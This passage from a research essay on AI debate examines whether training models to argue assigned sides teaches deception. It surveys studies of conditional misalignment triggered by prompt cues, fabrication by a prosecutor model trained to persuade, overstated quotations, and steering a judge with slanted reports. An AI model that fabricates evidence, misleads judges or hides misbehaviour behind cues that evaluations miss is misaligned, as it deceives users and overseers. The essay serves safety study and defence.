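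(k/50)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/50)ⁿ.

Every solution has a 2% chance of being chosen when n = 1, and the best one has about an 18% chance when n = 10. The critic's choices follow the same rule with the ranking reversed, since a lower judge's score for the solution is better for the critic.

On programming problems, strengthening the proposer against the judge alone raised its win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this. Strengthening the critic added almost nothing on average, although stronger critiques did help on five of the ten problems, mainly because they contained numerical counterexamples. Arcadia Alignment considers it an open question whether to optimise the critic.

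Even a helpful critique could be false in its details. In one example, the task is to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network. The proposer's formula is wrong, and the judge gives it a 59% chance of being right after a weak critique but no chance after a strong one. In the strong critique, the critic tests the formula on a centre point with two neighbors, where the formula gives 6, and claims the correct number is 4. The correct number is 5, because reaching the first neighbor takes one step and reaching the other takes four more on average. The critic reached the right verdict through a miscalculation, and selection for persuasiveness still favored the critique, so pressure to persuade can reward false statements even on the honest side.

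An untrained critic did not help in the DeepMind runs. Their results may differ from the simulation's because the two test different kinds of learning. Choosing among samples works on one problem at a time, whereas training a proposer's weights can teach it a trick that works on every problem, and an untrained critic will not learn to expose that trick. Kenton and colleagues found that learning to convince a judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them, perhaps because a judge's weaknesses are the same from one problem to the next.

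In a follow-up to the Arcadia study, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques from an untrained critic improved the proposer's accuracy considerably. Selecting the most damaging critique added little more, except on programming problems with a rebuttal round. A developer may therefore be able to spend extra computing power on more critiques instead of on training a more persuasive critic. Only a full training run can show whether an average of untrained critics would withstand a proposer that learns from thousands of problems.

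## Whether deception trained in one context appears in others

A developer who assigns sides or trains a critic needs to know whether a model that learns to mislead a judge will also mislead people outside debates. Nobody appears to have trained a model to debate and then measured how often it deceives people elsewhere, so the evidence comes from other kinds of training. Most of it concerns the disposition to deceive rather than the capability. It suggests that bad behavior learned in one context can disappear in ordinary conversations but return when a prompt resembles the training data.

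### Misbehavior that needs a cue

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code. Misaligned answers were more common when prompts contained cues from the training data. GPT-4o's rate rose from 20% to 65% when the prompt evoked coding.

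In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues studied what misalignment remains after a developer tries to remove it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of the insecure code and ordinary, helpful chat data, then asked each model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, ordinary prompts produced misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time from GPT-4o and less than 2.1% from GPT-4.1. When the researchers added a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) asking for the answer as a Python string, the rates rose to 22.3% and 31.2%, even with only 20% insecure code in the training data.

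The questions were still unrelated to programming, so the cue brought back the broad misbehavior and not just the insecure code. Raising the share of insecure code in the training data from 20% to 90% increased GPT-4o's rate of misbehavior under the code-like prompt only to 25.0%, and on some questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share.

Another of their mixtures is more like debate because its good and bad examples had the same form. All were recipes, and only those with fish contained a poisonous ingredient. After training on a mixture with 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions and did as well as before on TruthfulQA, a test of factual honesty. But it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

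Debate with assigned sides is a similar mixture, with true answers in place of the harmless recipes. The harmless recipes kept the misbehavior out of most conversations, which is encouraging. However, a false answer may be harder to recognise than fish, because it can look just like a true one. A model that cannot distinguish true answers from false ones may learn to mislead in response to a more obvious cue, such as the debate template, and then in response to anything that resembles it.

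A developer could also try to repair the model afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o first on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 chat examples. The repair took a lot of data, but after all 10,000 examples, misaligned answers had almost disappeared under ordinary prompts, and the code-like prompt produced them only 0.41% of the time, mostly on two of the eight questions.

Their explanation is that a network can fit bad examples either by changing its behavior everywhere or by tying the change to features of the prompts in which those examples appeared. Harmless chat data counteracts the first change but has little effect on the second, because it rarely contains those features. Debate differs in that the honest side uses the same template as the deceptive side. This should help, because half the speeches then train the network against deceiving in response to the template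 alone, but only to the extent that the honest side's speeches are in fact honest.

The size of all these effects may depend on superficial properties of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of good examples seemed to remove emergent misalignment almost at once, but largely because they differed in length from the bad ones. When the lengths matched, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The main DeepMind debates limited critiques to 150 words, and a model trained under such a limit could also learn to treat length as a cue.

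### Requests that become triggers

Under the persona theory of Marks and colleagues, a fault reveals little about a model's character if a user requested it. An experiment in *Conditional misalignment* partly supports this. The training data contained the same insecure code, but users asked for it and explained that they needed it for teaching. GPT-4.1 then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers wrapped the questions in a similar note about preparing class materials, the rate rose to 7.1%, even though the note said that the answer would contain no intentional errors. The rate stayed near zero for a control model trained on secure code and for GPT-4o trained on the requested insecure code (0.3%).

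Inoculation prompting instructs a model to show a fault during training so that the fault does not appear later, but unexpected prompts can still trigger it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting models gave misaligned answers when a system prompt described them as "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same description did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

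In another test, the training data contained 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography among 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the trained models said they were Hitler in 31% of answers when asked their name in the distinctive format of those 90 examples. The researchers then repeated the training under the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and seven of the ten resulting models made the claim in at most 1% of answers. But the rate was close to 100% when the test included that prompt, and it was also substantial when the test included "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar wording brought the claim back.

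This means that telling a debate-trained model to avoid a behavior can cue that behavior. For example, a company might add "do not try to win the argument" to the system prompt and make the conversation look more like a debate. The effect is hard to predict because results varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random seed.

### Lying on request, and what limits the spread

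The experiment closest to assigning a debater a side used a data set called Obvious Lies. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 obviously incorrect answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt instructing it to answer trivia this way and to handle "every other input truthfully and helpfully". They then asked it the usual eight questions, which are not trivia. When another model had written the training data, 21.6% of the answers given under the exact training prompt were misaligned, even though that prompt limited the lying to trivia. An instruction to mislead only when the assigned answer is false could fail in the same way.

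When GPT-4.1 had written the wrong answers itself, the rate fell to 11.6%, and prompts that only resembled the training prompt or stated its opposite no longer triggered misalignment. This training was only roughly on-policy, because the researchers discarded some answers by an arbitrary rule to give the model something to learn. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but not Qwen3-32B. In general, the less likely a model was to write the training text itself, the more conditional misalignment the text caused.

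Including reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment. After training on lies written by Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time under the training prompt. The rate was 3.1% when the data included Qwen's reasoning before each lie. The researchers suggest that the reasoning provides a harmless explanation for the lie, such as that the user wants a wrong answer. This can account for only part of the drop, because training on the same answers without the reasoning already lowered the rate to 6.3%.

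In the DeepMind debates, Kenton and colleagues met both of these favorable conditions by training the network on its own speeches and having it reason privately before each one. But reasoning should help only if it supplies an innocent explanation. For example, a debater might reason that it is defending the money answer because that is its assigned task. Reasoning that the judge will not notice an invented quotation would supply no such explanation.

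MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose work *Conditional misalignment* discusses, studied models trained in a realistic reinforcement learning pipeline at Anthropic. The models learned to cheat on training tasks and became more broadly misaligned as a result. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests in which the model acted as an agent. A debate-trained model would probably also go through chat training before release, and might likewise pass every test that looks like a chat.

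Inoculation worked better in that pipeline, reducing misalignment by 75 to 90%. Dubiński and colleagues point out that the training was on-policy and included reasoning, and that the tests did not include the inoculation prompt. They also suspect that inoculation works less well for behavior that ordinary text strongly associates with bad characters. Cheating on a test is a milder fault than sabotage, and defending an assigned answer is milder still, but inventing a quotation is no milder than cheating.

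### Training a model to prosecute

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model for convincing someone, which none of the fine-tuning experiments so far did. It used 1,221 criminal trials heard at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A model playing the prosecutor sees a fixed list of evidence and has three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger model. After each turn, the juror estimates the probability that the defendant is guilty. Because the list is fixed, an auditing model can check whether the prosecutor has made something up.

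They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for 100 steps with the reward

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1f,

where μ₀ is the juror's initial belief in guilt, μ₃ the belief after the third turn, and f a score for following the required format. A neutral juror started at 50% and a stubborn one at 10%. The prompt told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented, and the reward contained no term for honesty.

Against the stubborn juror, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six, and nearly every game came to include one, compared with 73% of games against the neutral juror. In one trial over a stolen bag of clothes, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note that was not in the evidence and surveillance footage from a public house.

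Fabrication also spread to tasks outside the training, which is the kind of leak that matters for debate. Wei and colleagues tested the models as an estate agent persuading a buyer to view a house and as a nutritionist advising a patient. Both models fabricated substantially more in these roles than before training, and the larger model's fabrications more than doubled. But both tests again asked the models to persuade someone, so they do not show that the models would fabricate when a user simply asks a question.

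In 8,800 games, the researchers compared the prosecutor's tactics with how far the juror's belief moved, adjusting for the strength of the case, the model and the prompt. Fabrication, distortion of real evidence and telling the juror what to believe were among the tactics most strongly associated with success. The reward did not require these tactics, since logical argument was also associated with success. But a reward for belief alone reinforces whichever effective tactic a model finds first, and when evidence is thin, fabrication may be easier to find than a good argument.

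### Whether the prosecutor knew

A fabricated claim is deception only if the model believes it is false. Wei and colleagues tested this by collecting 100 fabrications from each model at three points in training and asking the model, at each point, whether every claim was a true fact about the case. In the direct version of the test, the model saw only the case, the evidence and the claim. In the other version, it saw the conversation up to the turn where the fabrication had appeared, and the judge interrupted with a question that the model had to answer truthfully for the record.

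The fabrications from late in training were easier to recognise as false, but the model became worse at recognising them. When asked about the same set of claims, later versions accepted more of them as true. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication is hallucination, in which the model fails to see that the evidence does not support its claim. That part of the rise in fabrication does not count as deception, although it misleads the juror just as much.

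It is uncertain how large a part this plays. The test contained only false claims, so a model that had merely become more inclined to answer "true" to everything would have seemed worse at recognising fabrications. The models also made more mistakes when the judge questioned them mid-trial, which the researchers interpret as hallucination under pressure. But a prosecutor that lies to win might also lie when the judge asks whether it has lied, so the direct version is better evidence of an honest mistake.

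If debate training makes a network worse at checking its own claims against a text, a gate on the disposition to deceive would not contain the loss of accuracy, because the gate opens only when the network intends to mislead. A user who asked for a summary of a long report could then receive invented details from a model with no disposition to deceive.

### What reduced the fabrication

The simplest remedy Wei and colleagues tried was a prompt listing 31 permitted tactics and 11 forbidden ones. The prompt reduced the number of forbidden tactics per game by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger before any reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on honest examples beforehand reduced the number further, by up to 45%. Both effects faded as training continued, and the models sometimes listed the forbidden tactics correctly in their written reasoning just before using them in the argument.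 This agrees with the DeepMind result that a critic's reward outweighed its instructions.

Another attempted remedy was to train the models to detect fabrications. They became almost perfect at detection but used about as many forbidden tactics as before. Being able to recognize a false claim evidently does not stop a model from making one when the reward favors it.

Penalizing forbidden tactics worked best. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each one that the auditing model found. After 200 steps, the models used 55 to 57% fewer of these tactics per game, or 60 to 72% fewer if they had first learned from honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini. Distortion and fabrication declined less than coercive tactics such as dictating the verdict. Models trained with the penalty also became less persuasive than those trained without it, though the honest examples recovered some of that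 loss. The reduction carried over to the house and nutrition tasks, which suggests that honesty learned in one role can spread to others, as fabrication does.

The difficulty in debate would be finding an auditor. The auditor used here saw all the evidence, while the judge in the reading-comprehension debates could not see the story. A program could compare quotations with the text and penalise invented ones without knowing which answer is correct. That would catch the most blatant fabrications but not misleading uses of genuine quotations.

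### What an opponent and an honest side change

The table compares these kinds of training with debate. It includes two further cases, a competition for audiences and the hidden-role games of He and colleagues.

| Training | Opponent who can reply | How the prompt marks the role | Honest practice in the same format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code mixed with chat | No | Not at all | No |
| Poisoned fish recipes | No | By the topic | Yes, most of the data |
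| Obvious Lies | No | Requests false answers | No |
| Courtroom persuasion | No | Names the prosecutor and asks for honesty | Not separately |
| Competition for audiences | A rival, but no replies | Sets a persuasive task and asks for truthfulness | Not separately |
| Hidden-role games | Yes | Assigns a secret role | Yes, on the majority side |
| Debate with assigned sides | In some versions | Gives an answer to defend | Yes, half of the data |

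Fabrication should help a debater less when an opponent can contradict it. The Old Bailey juror heard nobody contradict the prosecutor, and its instructions said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. A defence lawyer could have used the fabricated surveillance footage against the prosecutor. The rise from one fabrication to six therefore probably overestimates the effect for debate, at least when the opponent knows the evidence and speaks after the fabrication. It may be a reasonable estimate for a critic that speaks last.

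Having a rival does not seem to be enough to keep a model honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had pairs of messages compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users, then trained two models of about 8 billion parameters on the messages the audience preferred. Neither competitor could respond to the other. Harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm, despite instructions to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms, such as a rise from 0.9% to 1.4% in misrepresentation in one model's sales pitches. Disinformation in that model's social media posts rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%, while in the other model's posts it fell. The tests used the same tasks as the training, so they do not show whether these behaviors would appear in other contexts.

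The hidden-role games share all three features with debate, and He and colleagues also tested for deception outside the games, in the assistant dialogues about bad news. The original model was truthful in 15.5% of the 290 dialogues. This rose to 26.2% after the model imitated winning players. After reinforcement learning, it was 20.8% at the main checkpoint and 23.9% at the end of the run. Neither figure differs significantly from 26.2%, though the test could have missed a change of several percentage points. Practice in hiding therefore changed the style of the model's deception without clearly changing how often it deceived. This is the most reassuring result for debate, but it comes from one small model that was already untruthful in most of these dialogues.

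Equal practice arguing the true side may help less than it seems to. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied how good examples limit the spread of a bad trait, using six combinations of traits such as sycophancy and dangerous medical advice. Replacing up to half of the bad responses under the inoculation prompt with good ones weakened the trait under that prompt roughly in proportion. On average, it made little difference under other prompts, where the trait was already rare. A small set of good examples under many different prompts kept it rare there. These examples were only 5% of the data, but the researchers repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training.

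Honest-side speeches resemble the good responses under the inoculation prompt because they use the same template as false-side speeches. By analogy, they should reduce misleading speeches within debates but have little effect on other conversations. A developer could get more protection by also including honest answers to ordinary questions, leading questions and requests for summaries. The choice of examples would matter, since Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that mislabeling bad responses as good substantially increased the leakage, while the opposite mistake had little effect. An honest-side speech that contains invented quotations should therefore not count as a good example just because its answer is true.

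Training a model in honest persuasion can also make it persuade in other contexts. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,000 truthful arguments for harmless claims, after removing every argument that relied on deception. They then had the model reply to users who doubted a claim, without instructing it to persuade them. The share of replies that tried to persuade the user rose from 23% to 59% on conspiracy theories and from 25% to 33% on claims about undermining human control of AI. It hardly changed on controversial topics.

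Each user message in the training data was a bare claim, and the reply argued for it. The model may have learned to defend any claim it is given, which is the advocacy rule from the travelling-family example. Chang and colleagues counted attempts at persuasion, not lies, and studied a single small model. Even so, their result suggests that practice arguing the *honest* side of debates could lead a model to argue for falsehoods outside debate, and a gate on the false side would not prevent this.

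### Requests that resemble a side assignment

If the disposition leaks mainly through cues, the important question for a deployed model is which ordinary requests look like debate. Nobody has tested this on a debate-trained model. Going by the prompts that debate experiments use, likely candidates include:

- **Making the case for something.** A user asks for the best argument for a policy, a grant application, a sales pitch or a legal brief. This is nearly the same instruction as "defend the position that the answer is" a given one.
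- **Justifying a stated answer.** A user says what they believe and asks for the reasons, as in the leading question about the travelling family.
- **Attacking someone else's work.** A request to find the flaws in a proof, a program or a job application matches the critic's role, including when there are no flaws.
- **Replying to an opposing text.** A user pastes in a critical review or the other party's letter and asks for a response. In debate, such a text comes from the opponent.
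- **Writing for an evaluator.** The prompt mentions a grader, a reviewer or an approval process. This is a common situation for AI agents that report on their own work.
- **Quoting from a document the reader has not seen.** The reading-comprehension debates gave the debaters exactly this advantage over the judge.

In the first of these, the user knows that the argument will be one-sided, so one-sidedness alone doesn't deceive them, though an invented statistic does. In the evaluator case, the reader expects a neutral account, so even a selective one may mislead them. The same habit carried over from debate would therefore do more harm where the resemblance to debate is less obvious to the people involved.

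A general evaluation could easily miss such leaks. Suppose one request in 200 contains a strong cue, and the model deceives in 20% of those cases and never otherwise. Its overall rate of deception would be 0.1%.

The wording of a prompt may also be a poor guide to its effect. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen models on harmful advice under the malicious-assistant prompt, then tested which of many other prompts brought the misbehavior back. For each prompt, they measured how closely the model's internal activity just before it began to answer resembled its activity on the training examples. This similarity predicted how strongly a prompt triggered the misbehavior, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.77 in the two models, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for similarity of meaning between the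 texts. In a second test, where the suppressed trait was writing in capitals, internal similarity again predicted well, while similarity of meaning was slightly misleading.

A developer could use the same measurement to rank real user requests by how similarly the network processes them and false-side prompts, then test the highest-ranking ones for deception first. The evidence is correlational and comes from small models, so a low score would not prove a request safe.

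Another option is to use a cue that users cannot type. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the inoculation prompt with a learned label, and in one test, none of 1,040 typed prompts reproduced the label's internal effect. On a programming task, though, typed descriptions of cheating still brought back the cheating in two of three models, and the method failed on an online argument task, the one closest to debate. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a special token was meant to contain bad behavior, but ordinary synonyms for the token, and even prompts that negated it, often triggered the behavior.

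## What an honest debater needs from the skill of deceiving

Although the skill of deceiving can leak, the honest debater may need some of it. Its opponent will try to mislead the judge, and the honest debater has a better chance of preventing this if it can work out how the opponent will try. If so, a perfect capability gate would do harm, because only the debater arguing for the false answer would have the skill. The honest debater has no such use for the disposition to deceive, though it may have that disposition anyway.

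### Foreseeing the lie

Irving and colleagues built a website for a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and try to persuade a judge who cannot see it. Each may reveal one pixel. Suppose the photograph shows a cat, and Alice says so, adding that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob has claimed that it is a dog, so he calls the green spot a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. To find that reply, she has to think through Bob's lie further than he did. A stronger player would have chosen the rectangle because no good lie could explain it. Irving and colleagues ran no formal experiment, but in informal play they found it extremely difficult to lie when the players knew the game.

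A network can lose the ability to expose lies. Irving and colleagues worry about a training cycle in which both agents become honest and get no practice at exposing lies, so lying becomes a winning strategy again.

Two equally good honest players each win half their debates. Suppose an honest player exposes a lie with probability q, and a liar wins whenever the lie isn't exposed. The liar then wins with probability 1 − q, so lying wins more often than honesty once q drops below one half. If q starts at 0.9 and loses a tenth of its value in each round of training without lies, it reaches 0.48 after six rounds. Lying then spreads, honest players get practice at exposing it again, q recovers, and the cycle can repeat.

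Assigning sides should prevent this, since half of all speeches then defend a wrong answer and the network always has false arguments to refute. Side assignment therefore rewards misleading speeches but also gives the network practice at refutation, and letting debaters choose their answers puts both at risk. A critic that comments on a proposer's work is somewhere in between, since it sees fewer real errors as the proposer improves.

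Irving and colleagues mention training against a pool of opponents saved at different stages as a partial remedy. The first AlphaGo program used such a pool, but later versions did not. Because saved opponents receive no updates, a pool would also let the network learn to refute lies without being rewarded for telling them. Alternatively, a developer could train a separate model to lie and never deploy it. Nobody appears to have tried either approach for this purpose, and the honest debater might learn to expose only the tricks those particular liars use.

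Foresight won't help against every lie. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) discusses the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes described in 2020. A debater can sometimes efficiently produce a dishonest argument that its opponent cannot efficiently refute. An honest debater may know that a chain of two hundred steps contains an error, and even why a liar would build such a chain, but still be unable to find the bad step. Solving this requires a different debate protocol or more computing power, rather than more insight into liars.

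### Whether good liars are good at catching lies

If foreseeing lies and telling them draw on the same abilities, people who lie well should also catch lies well. Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015), in *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*, tested 75 adults in groups of five. Participants took turns speaking for 20 to 30 seconds on topics such as animal testing, giving either their real opinion or a false one, while the other four judged which it was. The best liars and the best detectors could win £50. Participants who were better at distinguishing other people's lies from truths also told lies that were harder to distinguish from their own truths (a correlation of 0.47).

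The group had found the same link in 2012, although two earlier studies, in which liars and judges did not interact, had found none. The group's review, *Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013), reports that the common ability seemed independent of both cognitive and emotional intelligence. That fits poorly with the idea that the common ability consists of general abilities such as modelling beliefs.

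A more serious problem is that people hardly seem to differ in how well they detect lies. Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, found no dependable differences, in agreement with a large meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo. On a scale where 0 is pure noise and 1 is perfect consistency, the meta-analysis put the reliability of people's detection scores at 0.13. The reliability for how easily others could read a speaker was 0.67. Noise in two measurements limits how strongly they can correlate, and here the limit would be about

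√(0.13 × 0.67) ≈ 0.30.

The correlation of 0.47 is well above that. Either the face-to-face task measured detection much more reliably than most tasks do, or chance inflated the result. Wright and colleagues' participants were right 51.5% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

Some evidence from language models suggests that deceiving and detecting deception are not a single skill. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had 18 models play a game in which two impostors try to eliminate five crewmates without being caught. Over 2,054 games, they gave each model separate chess-style ratings as an impostor and as a crewmate. Models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning were much better impostors than the other models, but about equally good crewmates. *WOLF* (2025) lists several other studies in which models lied convincingly but detected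 lies poorly.

However, the crewmate rating is a rough measure of detection. Each crewmate wins or loses with four others, and crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks, so one crewmate who detects deception well changes the outcome less than one impostor who deceives well. The models also date from April 2025 or earlier.

Training a model only to detect deception tests the connection more directly. Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, did this with 250 simulated games of Avalon, in which three good players face two evil ones whose identity is secret. In each round, a good player acting as investigator writes down the case for and against every other player. For players under strong suspicion, the investigator also works out what those players want others to believe. After training on these notes, the best version of Qwen3-8B identified deceivers in new games better than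 GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro and about as well as Claude Opus 5.5. Every trained version also beat the untrained model on 20 games between humans.

So a model can get better at detecting deception without being rewarded for deceiving. Saad and colleagues measured detection, so their result doesn't show whether the model also got better at deceiving. It may have, because a model that can spell out what a deceiver wants its listener to believe has learned something useful for deceiving.

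The honest debater's task also differs from the one in these games, where the hard part is finding out who is lying. A debater that knows the right answer already knows that its opponent is defending a wrong one. It has to find the false step in the opponent's argument and make the judge see it, which depends on knowing the subject at least as much as on understanding liars. Style is little help in this. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that detectors fell to near-chance accuracy on argumentative texts in which deception did not coincide with factual error. But a debater with access to the story can check a quotation no matter how sincere it sounds. The honest debater therefore needs to understand deception but probably doesn't need to have practised it.

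### A misleading case for the true answer

A debater can mislead while defending the truth. Arnesen and colleagues print part of a debate about the travelling family between two copies of their fully trained model. The debater defending the missionary answer, again assumed to be true, says that the story explicitly describes the journey as a missionary endeavour. As evidence it quotes a character called Reba, who looks forward to a good-sized community where nobody has to stop at one child. The quotation is genuine and the answer is right, but the debater overstates what the quotation proves, because Reba doesn't mention a mission in it.

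Training can reward this. Suppose a candid speech, which admits that Reba speaks only of settling and having children, would leave the judge 65% confident in the missionary answer, and the overstated speech 85%. Under the training target of Arnesen and colleagues, the preference for the overstated speech would be

σ(7 × 0.85 − 7 × 0.65) = σ(1.4) ≈ 0.80.

The network learns to overstate, and it learns this on the honest side. A gate that responds to whether the assigned answer is false would do nothing about it. (The small Llama model may not have noticed that it was overstating. As with the fabrications of the Old Bailey prosecutor, a misleading claim can be an honest mistake.)

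An opponent's objections could discourage overstatement, depending on how much weight the judge gives them. In this debate, the other copy objected that Reba was talking about having children and that the story mentions no religious motive. Its point about the quotation was fair, although it was defending the wrong answer.

Many ways of misleading require no false statement. Saad and colleagues list 37 tactics, including cherry-picking, half-truths, misleading emphasis and "truthful misdirection". Milkowski's *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers 1,100 games of Among Us, in which models deceived mainly by equivocating and seldom by lying outright. A debater defending a true answer can use all of these tactics without saying anything a fact-checker would correct.

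### What debate training did for the judge

Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a model argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. They trained separate models for the two formats and tested them on 433 questions.

| Format | What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One advocate, assigned the correct answer half the time | 68% |
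| Ensembled consultancy | An advocate for each answer, judged separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both advocates together, neither having seen the other's speeches | 75% |
| Debate | Both advocates, who can reply to each other in a second turn | 77% |

These figures are averages over several stages of training. Stronger debaters helped the judge, whose accuracy on debates rose by four percentage points during training. Its accuracy on consultancies showed no clear trend as the consultants got stronger.

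When two copies of one network debate, the judge is right exactly when the honest side wins, so the honest side won about 77% of the time. It won 82.5% on questions where an early version of the model had chosen to defend the correct answer, and 65.7% on the remaining third, where that version had chosen the wrong answer. This is good for the accuracy of verdicts but less good for honesty, because on many of the questions in that third the winning debater was probably arguing against its own view.

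Refutation seems to have contributed little. Double consultancy, which rules it out, came within two points of debate, and in a separate experiment the judge was as accurate after one turn as after two. There is little sign in this setting that the honest side benefited from foreseeing lies or that the judge punished overstatement. Refutation seems to have mattered more in the DeepMind experiments, where the judge stayed accurate only when a critic attacked the solutions. A judge that can read the whole solution may find it easier to follow up an objection than one that sees only selected quotations.

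The fully trained debater used 96% more quoted words than it had before self-play. More quotation gives the judge more evidence, but Reba's remark shows that a genuine quotation can still mislead. The debaters' skill was also less specific to one judge than the consultants' skill: the correlation between win rates with the training judge and with an untrained GPT-4o was 0.98 for debate and 0.51 for consultancy. Both judges came from OpenAI, so the test is weak evidence about human readers, but it suggests that training against an opponent leads a model to make arguments that work on more than one judge. Such general skill would make a debater more useful when it argues the honest side, but also more dangerous when it argues the false one.

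### Arguing against one's own view

Carro and colleagues ran debates on contested moral questions that had no correct answer, so the results show the effect of sincerity apart from truth. Four models with no debate training each argued both positions, and all four were more persuasive when defending the one they had favored beforehand. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

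But a second measurement gave the opposite result. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model, one for the model's own view and one against it, without being told which was which. It rated the arguments against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence and attack the opponent more. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort, which may produce more elaborate arguments.

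Another possible explanation is the judge's own opinions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which judged the debates, picked the same position in about 85% of the repeated debates on a question, whichever models were arguing. If it shares many opinions with the debaters, a sincere debater will often be arguing for what the judge already believes. The models might then argue just as skilfully against their own views and still lose. GPT-5-chat's ratings of individual arguments fit this explanation, though that model may have had biases of its own.

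A developer therefore cannot rely on poor arguments to reveal an insincere debater. Even a debater on the honest side can be insincere. A network that wrongly believes the money answer may be practising deception when it argues for the correct one, the missionaries. A developer who counted only the judge's mistakes would miss this, because the judge reaches the right answer.

### Winning truthfully and still steering the judge

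Holland and colleagues study a subtler freedom, which remains even when every report is accurate enough to pass inspection. They model a protocol called debate with cross-examination, in which two debaters dispute whether a long computation, some of whose steps depend on human judgement, outputs yes with probability at least two thirds. Debater A says that it does. In each of T rounds, A reports the probability that the next step produces a 1, and the protocol draws the step's result at random using that probability. Debater B may stop the debate to challenge a report, in which case the judge samples the disputed step to see who is right. If B never objects, the result of the last step decides the verdict.

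An honest A estimates each probability p by sampling and reports the average, p̄. A steering A reports

p̄ + ΔQ,

where Δ is a small number and Q is +1 or −1, depending on some fact that is not under debate. In their example, the debate concerns whether a bridge is unsafe, and the hidden matter is whether neglected maintenance caused the damage. A can prove the bridge unsafe while choosing evidence that points to the maintenance crew.

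Two results show what A can get away with. Let K measure how much small errors in single steps can change the final answer, and let d be 150K, rounded up. If Δ is below 1/(16d), A's chance of winning against an honest B stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the true probability of a yes. Meanwhile, the information about Q that reaches the judge grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it approaches all there is to know about Q.

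With K = 1, d is 150 and Δ must be below 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds, while debates between language models last a few turns. Words leave much more room for emphasis than a reported probability does, but the theorems do not cover words. The theorems also assume that the hidden matter is truly uncertain beforehand and that no step is nearly certain to come out one way. They measure how much the judge could learn about Q, and what the judge learns might be true. Holland and colleagues mention the alternative objective of pushing the judge towards a chosen belief, but do not work it out.

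Their remedy gives B a second kind of challenge, against reports that lean consistently in one direction over the last W rounds. A debater that slants its reports by at least 1/(d√W) wins at most one in 150 debates, while an unslanted debater with a true claim still wins at least three in five. To catch slants as small as 1/(16d), B would need a window of 256 rounds, and the judge would have to do more work. B catches the slant by looking for a pattern across reports that seem harmless individually. To do this, it has to know what steering looks like, which is again a reason not to remove the honest debater's understanding of deception.

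### Which should be low and which high

An honest debater should have a low disposition to deceive, whichever answer it defends. A gate that only confines lying to the false side is not enough, because it permits overstated quotations and slanted selections of evidence. Training therefore has to penalise misleading statements on both sides, including misleading uses of genuine quotations such as Reba's remark.

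An honest debater should be good at understanding deception, especially at predicting what a liar will say and finding where the lie conflicts with the evidence. It needs less skill at inventing falsehoods. Training only on detection may develop this understanding with less of the skill at inventing, but nobody has shown that the two can be separated. If they can't, a network that can lie well but doesn't is a better honest debater than one that can't recognise a lie.

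The case for a low disposition to deceive is stronger than the case for a high capability. In a published transcript, a debater arguing the true side overstates its case, and the reward gives debaters a clear reason to do so. The case for high capability rests more on theory, since refutation made so little difference to the judge in the reading-comprehension debates. The capability should matter more as false arguments get harder for a judge to see through unaided, which is the situation debate was designed for.

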